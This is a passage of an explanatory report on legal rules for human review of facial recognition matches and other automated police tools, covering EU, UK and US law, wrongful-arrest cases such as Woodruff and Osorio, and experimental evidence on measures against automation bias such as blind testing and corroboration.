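Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The GDPR does not generally cover police investigations, but the EU's Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar restriction.

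Article 22, read literally, would not have stopped the detective, because he took part in the decision. Regulators have tried to prevent this reading. Green quotes guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office that a decision is still solely automated if a person has "rubber-stamped" it. Two court rulings from 2023 went further.

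In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, neither company might have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing and the bank might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

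Clearview's defence that it only supplies leads resembles SCHUFA's argument. By analogy, a face search could count as the decision if detectives nearly always acted on the result. But the court in SCHUFA's case was interpreting the GDPR, not the police directive. The German judges who referred the case had also found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Few police forces publish records that would show whether detectives act on face matches as consistently.

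In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts. Uber's software had flagged signs of fraud, and the company said that a specialist team had investigated and that two of its members had to agree before a driver lost an account. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement in 2021. The appeal court disagreed. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how they were qualified to judge the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

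A court that applied the Uber ruling's reasoning to the Fargo detective would ask about his training in face comparison and whether he had contacted Lipps, which nobody from his department had done. That makes it the European decision most likely to count against him, although it concerned the drivers' right to an explanation and came long after they had lost their work. A detective who expected such questions might change his habits, but the ruling would not block a particular warrant.

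### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it was taken without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what qualifies as meaningful. The Act applies the same test to police data.

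The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, as long as people can find out about them, challenge them and get a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone.

This wording emphasizes what the reviewer does, so an officer who clicked "approve" without looking at the photographs should fail the test. The imagined detective's case is less clear, but he might well pass. He looked at the evidence, formed an opinion and could have rejected the match, and the Act does not require a reviewer to have any information besides the software's.

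### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the tools as well as the decisions. It classes many police systems as high-risk, including most remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance.

| Provision | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No predictions that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | February 2025 |
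| Article 14 | High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight, and two people must confirm a remote biometric identification | December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Users must assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority | December 2027 |

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them for uses such as policing. Police in the EU already have to obey the ban on certain predictions, but they do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight.

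Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This awareness may not help much. In a Joint Research Centre study, a warning did not make hiring and banking professionals rate discriminatory advice as less fair.

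Corrêa and colleagues identify other gaps in the Act. It divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it, but lacks adequate rules for how those organisations should manage their overseers. It relies on transparency and explanations, which can make overseers defer more to the system. It also does not address how long a person should oversee a system, although attention fades during long periods of monitoring.

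Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if legislators consider the rule disproportionate, so it may not bind agencies that can detain someone because of a mistaken identification.

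Even where two people must verify a match separately, both could compare the same two photographs. Working separately should help them avoid copying each other, but a convincing lookalike could still fool both. Needing a colleague's agreement might stop a detective if the match was poor, but probably would not if it was close.

Article 26 will also forbid police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a search of recorded images. This rule is closer to the American cases than the two-person check is. The word "solely" again weakens the rule, because a detective can say he based his decision on both the output and his own comparison.

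The Article 5 ban covers systems that forecast how likely a person is to commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It does not cover face matches. It also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police could therefore use software to help assess a burglary suspect whose fingerprints they had found at the scene, but not to pick out a teenager because his family and friends resembled those of known burglars.

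Here the person must have evidence before using the software, which is much stricter than requiring them to review the result afterwards. This condition might have prevented some entries on a list like Pasco County's, but that list used arrests and suspected offences as well as other information. A police force could argue that such records are facts about crime, or that its analysts' vetting meant the list did not rest solely on profiling. The ban applies to assessments of people, so it does not cover forecasts about places.

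### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

American courts have no general rule on automated decisions. They ask whether an officer had probable cause, as the Fourth Amendment requires. The most direct ruling on a face match unsupported by other evidence came on 6 November 2026.

After someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in Kentucky, Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, used face recognition to identify the suspect as Alain Vizcay Osorio. CaraComp (2026), a company that sells face comparison software, describes Osorio as a Nebraska man. Police arrested and jailed him in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

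ID Tech reports that, according to Osorio's complaint, the Florence Police Department's policy allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads and never to establish identity by itself. Osorio alleges that Kilmer did not adequately investigate or verify who he was. CaraComp reports clear differences in face shape and features between the man in the surveillance footage and Osorio's photographs. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

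Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the case, claiming qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion that someone committed a crime. The warrant did not change his decision, because he saw good reason to think no judge would have approved it if told fully how Kilmer had arrived at Osorio's name.

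At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Nobody has yet tested Osorio's account against Kilmer's, and Kilmer can raise immunity again after both sides have gathered evidence. Other courts don't have to follow one district judge's ruling.

CaraComp suggests that a detective can now lose his immunity for breaking his department's rules. That probably overstates the ruling, since courts do not usually treat a breach of internal policy as a constitutional violation. The policy matters more as evidence that Kilmer had reason to know a match was not enough.

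The ruling would clearly cover a detective who copied a name from the screen into a warrant application. If the detective also compared the photographs, the outcome would depend on whether a judge accepted his opinion as corroboration. That opinion should carry little weight, because the software had already selected the face for its resemblance to the suspect's. But the detective's lawyer could argue that a human had made the identification, so the arrest did not rest on AI alone.

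### Why Porcha Woodruff lost her case

Fifteen months before the Osorio ruling, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective in the Porcha Woodruff case. The court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what appears to be thorough human review.

After a carjacking in January 2023, Detective LaShauntia Oliver sent the police department's intelligence unit a picture of a woman who had returned the victim's phone to a petrol station. The unit's search produced 73 candidates. Eight people, including Oliver and the victim, then accepted the identification of Woodruff. An investigator chose her from the candidates, a crime analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked her from a photo lineup. Oliver requested a warrant, her captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorised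 the warrant and a magistrate signed it.

Police also had a promising lead that did not come from the software. They had arrested a man driving the stolen car, and when they showed him the woman's picture, he called her "Trinidad Trinity" and said they were Facebook friends. The victim had also said the woman's name was Trinidad.

An officer with a valid warrant generally has a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. To overcome it, Woodruff had to prove that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something that mattered to probable cause. Judge Judith Levy could consider only what Oliver had written in the application when deciding whether the warrant was valid on its face.

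This made it almost impossible for Woodruff to base her case on the checks that Oliver had not done. Oliver did not know about the pregnancy when she wrote the application, so she could not have deliberately left it out. Woodruff's lawyer also had not cited any law requiring officers to keep investigating when they know of no evidence in the suspect's favour.

Woodruff had a better argument about her tattoo. Oliver had read a criminal record listing one on Woodruff's arm, and had seen none on the woman in the video. The judge thought that leaving this out might have been negligent, but negligence was not enough. The record did not describe the tattoo's size or exact position, so the video might not have shown it.

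The law therefore gives officers a reason not to look for an alibi. A suspect may have a strong case if a detective finds an alibi and hides it from the judge, but a detective who never looks has nothing to hide. Robert Dillon's lawsuit relies on evidence being withheld, since the Florida officer allegedly made several checks and left their results out of the warrant application.

The ruling did not settle whether a face match can spoil a later lineup. In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU argued that it can, but her lawyer told the court he was not adopting that argument, so the judge could not decide the case on that ground. The judge still called the ACLU's points about the technology's limits compelling. The picture used for the search came from low-quality video and showed a woman whose hat covered her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's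 lawyer planned to appeal.

Detective Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff at the detention centre. She called a superior, tried to reach prosecutors and told the magistrate that police had the wrong person. But she had no power to cancel the warrant or end the case that her request had started. Woodruff was released that evening on a $100,000 personal bond, and prosecutors did not drop the charges for another 19 days.

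### What the warrant leaves out

A judge cannot review a face match without knowing about it. In an Ohio murder case, *State v. Tolbert*, a detective obtained a search warrant based on an identification from Clearview's software. Someone had warned him that the result was only a lead, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief by defence lawyers and civil liberties groups. His warrant application did not mention face recognition.

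Tolbert's lawyers compared the match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert* reports that the trial judge agreed and excluded the evidence police found in the search. Prosecutors appealed.

Police could lose a murder case if a court excludes evidence, which gives them a stronger reason to be open about a match than the small chance of a lawsuit does. But excluding evidence helps only people whom prosecutors are still trying to convict. Lipps, Woodruff and Osorio had their charges dropped, so it could not have undone the harm of their arrests.

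### Detroit's rules on lineups and warrants

When police arrested Woodruff, Detroit already had a policy, adopted in 2019, that a face recognition result was "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" and needed further investigation (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). Officers could satisfy this policy by going straight to a lineup, as they did with Woodruff. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that a lineup could be tainted if it contained the person who looked most like the suspect.

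In June 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit by agreeing to new rules, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). They change what detectives must do at several points:

- Officers may request a face search only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
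- Before holding a lineup, they need an independent and reliable reason to suspect the person found by the search.
- The lineup may not include the photograph that the search returned. The officer running it must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the pictures one after another.
- An arrest or warrant request needs further independent, reliable evidence, even if a witness has picked the suspect.
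- Any warrant request naming the person must include a report on the face search.

The report must include the original search picture and any edited version, and note anything that might make the match less reliable, such as poor light or a covered face. It must also warn that every result is wrong if the offender has no photograph in the database.

Examiners must also state how many other photographs of the same person the database contains and when police took them. Suppose the database holds six pictures of a man taken over ten years, and only one appears among the candidates. If he were the offender, one might expect some of the other five to appear too. Their absence gives the prosecutor and the judge a reason to question the match, though it does not prove the match wrong, since he may have aged or grown a beard.

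The rules also require two examiners and a supervisor to sign off on each lead. This adds little to what Detroit did in 2023, when an investigator, an analyst and a manager all approved the match to Woodruff. The requirement for independent evidence is a bigger improvement. The imagined detective's opinion of two photographs would not meet that requirement, and he could not strengthen his case by showing one of the photographs to a witness.

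Detroit's limit on which crimes qualify for a face search would have stopped several cases even earlier. Williams was accused of stealing watches from a shop, and the Lipps and Osorio cases concerned bank fraud. Detroit officers can no longer request a face search for any of these offences. The limit also means that some thieves and fraudsters will probably go unidentified.

The policy does not define "independent reliable evidence", and its examples include eyewitness testimony. A detective might claim that a witness's description of the suspect's hair and build supports the match, much as the Fargo detective cited Lipps's hairstyle and body type. A supervisor or prosecutor would then have to recognise that the description fits thousands of people.

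Violating Detroit's face recognition rules counts as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the settlement and the city may not weaken the new protections. The police also agreed to audit cases going back to 2017 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face recognition lead, and to notify prosecutors if they found no independent evidence. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the policies the best in the nation, though the ACLU helped negotiate them and would prefer that police not use face recognition at all.

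### State laws against arrest on a match alone

Fifteen US states had limited police use of face recognition by the end of 2024, according to CaraComp, and seven states do not allow an arrest based solely on a match. Montana and Utah require warrants. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in applications for arrest warrants, ID Tech reports.

Washington's 2020 face recognition law requires "meaningful human review" of government decisions that rely on the technology and have significant effects. It defines this as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. A trained detective who compared two photographs and agreed with the software would satisfy this requirement. But the law also forbids police from using the software's result as the sole basis for probable cause, so the detective would still need other evidence before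 making an arrest.

These laws differ mainly in how much evidence they require beyond a facial recognition match. Under a rule that says only that a match cannot be the "sole basis" for an arrest, a match and a lineup might be enough. That combination led to the arrests of Williams and Woodruff. Maryland requires independently obtained evidence to support a match, which should exclude a detective's comparison of the same photographs, though a court might still accept a witness's choice from a lineup. Detroit's rules go further by requiring other evidence before police can put the matched person in a lineup.

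Some rules regulate the software instead. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows police to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank for each department to fill in. Better software would reduce the number of false matches that reach detectives, but detectives could still accept those that remained, which would probably be harder to spot.

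## Ways to make review work, and the evidence for them

Fargo and Detroit rewrote their rules after wrongful arrests, but hardly anyone has tested such rules on working detectives. Most of the evidence comes from crime laboratories and from experiments on volunteers or medical staff. The table ranks the main proposals by the strongest kind of evidence for each. A proposal can rank low because it is hard to test. Corroboration, the most useful proposal for police, is in the bottom row.

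| Strongest evidence | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Tests in real casework | Planting known cases among routine ones; lineups run by an officer who does not know which person is the suspect |
| Experiments only | Judging before seeing the machine's answer; a second reviewer who does not know the first verdict; screens that force reflection; explanations and scores; written reasons; limits on caseload |
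| Individual cases and argument | Rechecking a sample of approvals; corroboration; telling the judge and the defence about the search |

### Planted cases at Houston's crime laboratory

Staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, the city's crime laboratory, make up cases with known answers and slip them in among the real ones. Analysts elsewhere also take proficiency tests, but they know when they are taking one, as Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) pointed out when it extended its programme to fingerprints. People who know they are being tested may take more care than usual.

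CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), from a US research centre on forensic statistics, reports two years of tests of fingerprint examiners at one laboratory. The laboratory planted 376 prints in 144 cases. Examiners ran them through software that returns a ranked list of similar prints, much as a face recognition search does with faces, and decided whether any of them matched. They never matched a print to the wrong person. They found no match for 41% of the prints although the right person was in the database, but the software had returned the right print for only two of them.

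In about 150 searches, the software's candidate list did not include the correct match, and the fingerprint examiners rejected every candidate. With no errors in that many searches, the true rate of false matches on such lists is probably below 2%. In the passport experiment, participants wrongly picked somebody from about 55% of the lists that did not contain the applicant. A detective would probably not do as well as the fingerprint examiners, because the examiners have specialist training and similar fingerprints may be easier to tell apart than similar faces. But people can evidently learn to reject a whole candidate list.

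The Houston figures measure reviewers' accuracy but do not show that planting cases improves it. Planting cases also requires case managers who stand between the people requesting tests and the analysts, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. Without them, an analyst could learn that a case was fake by phoning the detective. Charts in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) show roughly 350 planted cases for 2025 across all the center's sections.

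A police force could test its reviewers by planting a photograph of a volunteer who is not in its face database, so that the right response would be to reject every suggested match. A supervisor would need to know about the test and stop the case before anyone applied for a warrant.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, suggest that the software add faces of people known to be innocent to each candidate list, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. They have not tested this. Suppose each list has five real candidates and five of these fillers, all equally similar to the offender. When the offender is absent, about half of the wrong picks will be fillers. If reviewers picked fillers 15 times in a year, they probably also picked innocent real candidates about 15 times, errors that would otherwise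 have gone unnoticed.

### Lineups run by an officer who does not know the suspect

An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can influence a witness without meaning to, for example by asking "are you sure?" only when the witness picks someone else. A department can avoid this by having an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect run the lineup. This takes some staff time, and a small department can instead put the photographs in shuffled folders so that the officer cannot see which one the witness is viewing.

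Police have tried this in real cases, usually together with showing the photographs one at a time. *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures* (Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratory studies mostly favoured showing photographs one at a time, but field studies were inconclusive or favoured showing them together. One of the field studies, an Illinois pilot programme, changed both how the photographs were shown and what the officer knew, so it cannot show the effect of either change alone.

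*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs so that the suspect stood out. This made witnesses more likely to pick him when they saw all the photographs together, but not significantly so when they saw them one by one. However, an innocent person found by face recognition stands out because he looks like the man the witness remembers, and showing his photograph alone does not change that. Nor can an officer who does not know who the suspect is correct this. In Robert Dillon's case, a colleague of the investigating officer ran the lineup, and the McDonald's manager still picked Dillon.

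### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

Linear sequential unmasking is a forensic procedure that controls the order in which an examiner sees information. In a face search, the examiner would first study the picture from the crime alone and write down which features are visible and how reliable they look. The examiner would then see the candidates, with the similarity scores shown last or not at all. The examiner may revise earlier notes but must record each change.

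The procedure is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which someone looks at a suspect's face and then "finds" the same features in a blurred image. The FBI moved towards it after its laboratory wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* similarly recommends that detectives watch the video before reading what witnesses said about it.

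Stewart and Kukucka showed that extra information can affect how people judge the results of a face search. They asked 149 volunteers to compare a suspect's picture with three innocent candidates. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, but they did not pick him more often. In the other task, they randomly assigned the candidates biographies. Of the volunteers who picked someone, 51% chose the man described as having committed similar crimes, 26% the man described as being in prison at the time, and 23% the man described as a former coastguard. The two tasks used different faces, so they do not show that biographies matter more than scores.

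*Who Goes First?* (2022) reports one of the more realistic tests of having reviewers judge a case before they see the algorithm's answer. In the experiment, 19 radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in veterinary X-rays. Eleven saw an AI system's answers from the start, while eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded a diagnosis first. The extra step did not noticeably slow them down.

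It also did not make them more accurate. Both groups were right about 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the AI alone. Those who had committed to a diagnosis revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same problem in other research, where experts who judged first made less use of advice that was better than their own opinion.

Whether the procedure helps therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong. On the findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who judged first were about four percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. With 19 participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. But the top candidate in a police search may well be wrong that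 often, so the procedure could suit police better than radiologists.

One objection to hiding information from examiners is that context can help them reach the right answer. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes William Thompson's reply, which modelled the process mathematically. Irrelevant information can lead an examiner to accept weaker evidence of a match, and in his model this markedly raised the risk of convicting an innocent person. The jury may also hear the information separately, so that it counts twice. A practical compromise for a police force is to keep a suspect's criminal record from the person comparing faces and give it to the detective, who can weigh it separately.

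### A second reviewer who does not know the first verdict

Stewart and Kukucka also recommend blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing what the first one decided. They cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. This suggests that knowing a colleague's decision could also sway the second examiner.

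If the second examiner receives only the matches that the first one approved, they can infer the first examiner's verdict. To keep it secret, the department would have to mix in some rejected candidates, which adds work. Houston's laboratory uses planted cases to test its blind verification of firearms and fingerprint comparisons.

Experiments that combined independent ratings of faces support the idea, but do not show how many wrongful arrests it would prevent. A convincing lookalike could still fool both reviewers.

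### Screens that force people to think

"Cognitive forcing" designs are meant to make people reason before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. One hid the AI's suggestion until the user asked for it, another made the user answer first, and the third imposed a 30-second wait.

The researchers analysed answers from 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right for three-quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others saw them with one of the forcing designs. The table gives the share of correct answers, and its first column is estimated from the other two.

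| | Meals where the AI was right | Meals where the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| AI with explanation | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| AI with explanation and forcing | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without any AI. It made no significant difference to the overall share of correct answers, probably because people also followed the AI a little less often when it was right. None of the three designs did significantly better than the others.

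Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues gave people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments with a total of 474 people, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting text. But *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings.

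Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried another way to prompt reflection. They gave 192 people difficult questions and access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but again did not improve their accuracy overall.

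The main drawback is that people tend to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). An officer who has to wait 30 seconds for every result may check email in the meantime.

### Explanations, scores and the wording of advice

Explanations can make deference worse. In the carbohydrate experiment, on meals the AI got wrong, 49% of people without AI found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw its suggestion with an explanation. The experiment had no group that saw a suggestion alone, so the suggestion may account for most of the drop. Adding a warning when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

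An explanation should be more useful when it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. For example, following a marked route through a maze takes seconds, while finding the way out can take minutes. A list of matching facial features doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the reviewer still has to judge whether two noses are alike. A note that the candidate lives 1,000 miles from the crime would be much easier to use.

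The wording of a system's advice may also affect whether reviewers adopt its bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians chose between sending medical help and calling the police in mental health emergencies. Without AI, their choices showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same system only flagged a feature of the case.

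By analogy, software that labels a result "similar face" should be safer than software that labels it "match". The change is easy to make but offers limited protection. West Fargo police said only that Angela Lipps had "similar features" to a potential suspect, and Fargo police still built a case against her.

### Written reasons and lighter caseloads

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting a machine's answer takes more work than accepting it. The Home Office's immigration tool reportedly creates this imbalance by requiring officials to explain only their rejections. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. When they rejected a figure, half only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

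People who had to type the correction objected less often. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. In effect, the extra work made them demand stronger evidence before objecting. That might be harmless for emissions data, but before an arrest, a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm.

Requiring reasons for agreement as well would remove the imbalance, though Beck and colleagues did not test this. In routine work, an official who handles 60 recommendations a day would spend four hours writing if each took four minutes. The requirement is more practical for arrests, which are far fewer. The form should ask what evidence, apart from facial resemblance, connects this person to the crime, because an officer can answer a general request for reasons with "strong resemblance" every time.

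Caseload limits have less direct support. The experiments on face matching under time pressure gave people only seconds to decide. In Beck and colleagues' raw data, time on the task was almost unrelated to accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, slower people were more accurate and caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so careful people may have been slower. Bonus pay for accuracy made no difference.

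A sensible caseload limit would be based on how long a proper check takes. If it takes six hours to establish where a suspect was, a detective with 30 hours a week for this work can check five leads. A department that runs 50 searches a week for that detective is relying on the other 45 leads not resulting in arrests. Detroit's restriction of face searches to certain serious crimes also limits the caseload.

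### Rechecking approvals

Rechecking a random sample of approved matches would show how often reviewers let errors through, but it would prevent few wrongful arrests directly. If a department rechecked one approval in ten before acting on it, and the second check caught 80% of the errors, the department would prevent 8% of wrongful arrests. Officers might also take more care if they knew someone could recheck any case.

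Arrests based on face searches are probably rare in most departments, so a department could recheck every case. There is often time to do this before the arrest. Prosecutors charged Lipps about two weeks before the marshals arrested her, which was long enough to request her bank records. Fargo's new monthly audit would come too late for some people in her position because it reviews searches that have already taken place.

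### Why corroboration is different

The measures described so far are meant to improve a person's judgement of the software's output. Corroboration adds evidence that the software did not use, such as an alibi, a phone's location or a bank record. This evidence can also be wrong, for example because a husband used his wife's card or a suspect left his phone at home, but these errors don't depend on whether the suspect looks like the offender.

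A second review of the same photographs can add little evidence of guilt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suspect is as likely to be innocent as guilty after a face match and one review. A colleague then looks at the same photographs and agrees with the match. If colleagues agree with 95% of the correct matches they review and 80% of the wrong ones, the probability of guilt rises from 50% to only 54%.

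The detective obtains phone records instead. Suppose the records would place 80% of guilty suspects near the crime, but only 2% of innocent suspects who live in another county. If they place such a suspect there, the probability of guilt rises from 50% to about 98%. The same record is much weaker evidence against a suspect who lives around the corner. If it would also place 30% of innocent neighbours near the crime, the probability rises only to 73%.

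The check can also clear a suspect. If bank records would place half of innocent suspects elsewhere at the time of the crime but only 1% of guilty ones, finding such a record lowers the probability of guilt from 50% to about 2%. Failing to find one proves little, because many innocent people spend the evening at home without buying anything.

More research does not always provide corroboration. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people looked online for evidence about an AI system's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The Fargo detective looked at Lipps's social media, but just found more pictures of the same face. A detective can reduce this risk by first writing down what would rule the suspect out, such as a card payment in Tennessee on the day of the fraud, and then looking for it.

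The evidence for requiring corroboration comes mainly from individual cases. For example, The Washington Post reported that police did not check an alibi in six of eight cases. Such cases show that a check could have prevented particular arrests, but not how often detectives would do it properly if a rule required it, or how many guilty people would go free because no other evidence existed. Checking phone and bank records also intrudes on the privacy of people who may be innocent, so a detective should start with simpler steps, such as calling an employer.

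### Telling the judge and the defence

A judge who knows that a suspect's name came from a face search can ask what other evidence points to that person. Detroit's rules already require a warrant request to include the picture used in the search. Warrant requests should also state how many candidates the software returned and what police found when they looked for contrary evidence. Adding this information takes little work, although police may lose some warrants they would otherwise have obtained.

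Disclosure to the defence comes later but may shorten a wrongful detention. If Lipps's lawyer had known at once that the match came from a fake identity card, he could have challenged it then. The cases of Osorio and Dillon show why judges need this information, but there seems to be no experiment on whether it improves their decisions. A judge who treats the software as infallible might even sign a warrant more readily because of it.

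### What police forces have published

No police force appears to have published a comparison of wrongful arrests, or of reviewers' mistakes, before and after adopting any of these measures. Detroit agreed to its rules in 2024 and Fargo introduced its own in 2026. The Metropolitan Police publishes figures on its live cameras but not on the alerts that its operators reject. Houston's laboratory shows that an agency can publish reviewers' results, and its fingerprint work is similar enough for police to copy the method.

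If a department reported no wrongful arrests after changing its rules, that would be weak evidence that the change had worked, because such arrests are rare and often take many months to become public. The department could find out sooner by giving reviewers planted cases, because it would know the correct answer to each one from the start.

### When no effective check exists

If reviewers cannot catch a tool's errors, an agency can decide not to use it. In the carbohydrate experiment, AI helped people overall because it was right three-quarters of the time. If their success rates stayed the same, people with forcing designs would do worse than people without AI once the AI was wrong more than about 55% of the time. People using AI without them would do worse once it was wrong more than about 44% of the time. The top candidate in a search of poor images could easily be wrong more often than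 that.

The harm may also fall unevenly across racial groups. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) cites Johnson and colleagues, whose analysis of more than 1,000 US cities found that police use of face recognition contributed to a wider racial gap in arrests. Cities that adopt the technology may differ from others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

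Defenders reply that police also arrest the wrong people without software, because witnesses misidentify strangers and informants lie. Stewart and Kukucka note that false or misleading forensic evidence has contributed to more than 1,000 wrongful convictions. Only 16 wrongful arrests after face searches are publicly known in the United States. But the two figures cover different periods and kinds of error, and neither is a rate, so they cannot show which method is safer.

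The reply that ordinary police work also makes mistakes is strongest when a face search replaces something worse, such as a tip from an unreliable informant. Often, though, the search produces a suspect in a case that would otherwise have none, so its mistakes add to the existing ones. Suppose police without the tool arrest 100 people for a certain kind of theft, four of them wrongly. With the tool they arrest 200, 12 of them wrongly. The share of wrong arrests rises only from 4% to 6%, but the number triples, and police also catch 92 more thieves. Someone who thinks catching those thieves doesn't justify wrongly jailing eight more people should oppose using the tool for these thefts, but might accept it for murders.

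Short of a ban, a rule could allow police to run a face search only when they have other evidence to test the result against, such as a fingerprint or a payment record from the scene. They could not search with a blurred image and no other evidence, which is where a wrong match is hardest to detect. Some offenders would escape as a result, but police could still run the searches that are easiest to check.

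Forecasts about people offer no such compromise, because no record can show in advance that a teenager will not commit a burglary. This makes the case for abandoning them stronger, unless a trial shows that they prevent enough crime to justify the extra stops and arrests. Gunshot alerts are harder to judge, because switching them off avoids some bad stops but could leave wounded people waiting for help if nobody calls 911. A city could send ambulances and officers to look for victims while forbidding stops based on an alert alone.
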